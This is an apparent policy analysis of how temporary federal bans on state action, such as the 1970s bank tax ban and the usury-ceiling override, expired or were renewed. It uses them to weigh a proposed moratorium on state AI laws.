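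The law was structured like the 1998 Act. Congress asked the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a standing federal body, to report by the end of 1974, leaving a year to legislate. The commission reported in September 1975. Cannon (1976) explains in *Enrolled Bill S. 2672*, a White House memo to President Ford, that Congress extended the ban to September 12, 1976, to give itself the full year it had planned. Ford signed the extension eight weeks after the ban expired, and Congress made it retroactive, as it did with the internet tax ban in 2004.

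The Federal Reserve wanted the ban to continue until Congress passed a good replacement. Its vice chairman, Stephen Gardner (1976), told a Senate subcommittee that differing state taxes could cost banks more in paperwork than in tax and drive them out of some states. The commission had proposed that a state could tax an outside bank only if the bank had a substantial physical presence there, such as an office or regular staff. Gardner thought this was too vague because a loan officer's occasional visits might count. If Congress couldn't finish a better bill by September, he wanted another extension.

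Congress passed neither, which left only a rule against discriminating against national banks. The American Bar Association tried to restore a limit in 1982, proposing that a state could tax an outside bank only if the bank had a business location there and more than $1 million in local payroll or receipts (Todres 1984, *Multistate Taxation of Depositories*). In a later report for the commission, McCray (1989) still found no federal restriction beyond the rule against discrimination.

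Her account shows little sign of the predicted retreat from interstate lending. By 1989, 46 states allowed some form of interstate banking, and one Massachusetts savings bank with no walk-in office had attracted depositors from most of the country within six months. Interstate banking clearly survived the end of the ban, but this doesn't prove that the state taxes were harmless, because states were removing their own barriers to outside banks and technology was making distance less important.

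### The override of interest-rate limits

In 1974 market interest rates rose above the legal maximum in Arkansas, Montana and Tennessee, so banks there had little reason to lend. Congress let federally insured lenders ignore state limits on business and farm loans of $25,000 or more and charge up to five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate. If the discount rate was 8%, a bank in Arkansas could charge 13% on a $50,000 farm loan, or $6,500 a year, instead of the $5,000 that the state's 10% limit allowed.

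The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3838 Debt Obligations and Usury Ceilings* (1974) says the cutoff date for overriding state usury limits, July 1, 1977, was meant to give states time to change their constitutions and laws. Any state could also opt out at once by passing a law. Bank regulators supported the override, as did Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Senate majority leader, and Bill Brock of Tennessee. The president's Council of Economic Advisers recommended vetoing the whole bill, mainly because another part allowed new federal limits on interest rates. Defenders of state limits argued more generally that ordinary borrowers need protection from lenders and that states should decide the matter.

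The override ended on schedule, and Congress did not renew it for 28 months. Rates had fallen since 1974, so fewer lenders needed it. When rates rose again, Congress restored the override in three steps (Anderson 1981, *An Economic Analysis and Brief Legislative Overview of Usury Ceilings*). In November 1979 it revived the override for states whose constitutions voided loans above 10%. In December it added every state with a limit in its constitution. In March 1980 it extended the override to all states, again with a three-year term for business and farm loans, and soon lowered the minimum loan to $1,000. The 1980 law also permanently overrode state limits on ordinary home mortgages, unless a state opted out within three years. By July 1981, eight states had rejected some part of the law.

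State officials would therefore have been wrong to treat the July 1977 expiration as final. The temporary override had shown Congress a workable method, which it could use again when rates rose. An AI override could likewise expire quietly and return after several states passed conflicting laws.

The opt-out made the 1974 override easier for states to accept than the AI proposals would be. A state that wanted its own limit had to vote for it, but didn't need help from Congress. AI companies would probably resist such a clause because California and New York, whose rules are among those that matter most to them, would be likely to use it.

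When Congress replaced the 1974 override, it also kept the override in force for loans that banks had already made under it, so a borrower could not later call a 13% loan illegal. An expiring AI law would create a similar problem, so the bill should say whether states may apply their rules to models that companies built during the ban.

### Why some ended

Whether Congress received a finished study does not explain why some bans ended and others did not. Congress received the reports it had ordered on income taxes, bank taxes and spaceflight, but only the bank tax ban ended. Congress extended the spaceflight ban even though RAND's report recommended ending it. The internet tax ban also continued after the 1998 commission's report.

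Congress did not end any of these bans by enacting a permanent replacement rule, and the bank tax ban ended without one. In 1959, 1973 and 1998, Congress restricted state taxes partly to allow time for a more uniform system, but it did not enact that system after any of the three studies. Supporters of the 2025 AI moratorium similarly promised a national AI framework. The three failures don't prove that Congress would have failed on AI too, but they give states a good reason to want the federal rules in the same bill as the ban.

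Congress deadlocked over both the 1959 income tax law and the bank tax ban, but only the ban had an end date, so it expired while the 1959 law stayed in force. Nellen concludes, as Gore had suggested, that a temporary law should specify an end date to make follow-up action more likely. The bank case only partly supports this, because the deadline returned the power to the states but did not get Congress to write a better rule. Congress mostly extended the spaceflight and internet tax bans when their deadlines came.

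The more important difference seems to be whether anyone would mind a ban's expiration enough to insist on renewal. Spaceflight companies faced rules aimed at their vehicles, and members of Congress feared blame for taxes on internet bills. In the bank case, the clearest demand for another extension came from the Federal Reserve, and few voters would have noticed a tax on an out-of-state bank. Lenders had less use for the interest-rate override when rates fell, and they got it back when rates rose. These explanations fit the four outcomes, but with so few cases it is easy to find one that fits after the fact.

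An AI override would have determined beneficiaries, as the spaceflight ban does, and they have far more money to spend on politics than the banks of 1976 appear to have spent on this question. Unlike the spaceflight ban, it would also have organized opponents. None of these cases had both to the same degree, so none shows which side would win at a deadline.

### How much four cases can prove

Congress set end dates for four of these restrictions, including the internet tax ban but not the 1959 law. Two of the four ended. The original interest-rate override ended on its first end date, though Congress later revived it, and the bank tax ban ended, but not on its first end date.

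Two of the four bans ended, but that 50% rate means very little. Even if the four had been a random sample from a long list of similar laws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample wasn't random, because Thierer listed the tax and spaceflight bans to suit his argument and the other two were included because they ended. Choosing different cases could move the rate in either direction.

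A list of temporary bans made from memory probably includes too many that lasted. Lawyers still have to deal with the 1959 law, while the bank tax ban is now a historical note in the US Code, as Justia's copy shows. A search of current law alone would also miss most of the bans that ended. A better estimate of how often such bans last would start with every federal law since the 1950s that restrained states until a fixed date, including the expired ones, and record what Congress did at each deadline.

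Congress does not always renew such bans. It let the bank tax ban end against the Federal Reserve's advice and without a replacement. But a first deadline may not hold, so a state official facing a three-year AI override could reasonably plan for at least one extension or revival. These cases are not enough to support a precise probability of a permanent ban.
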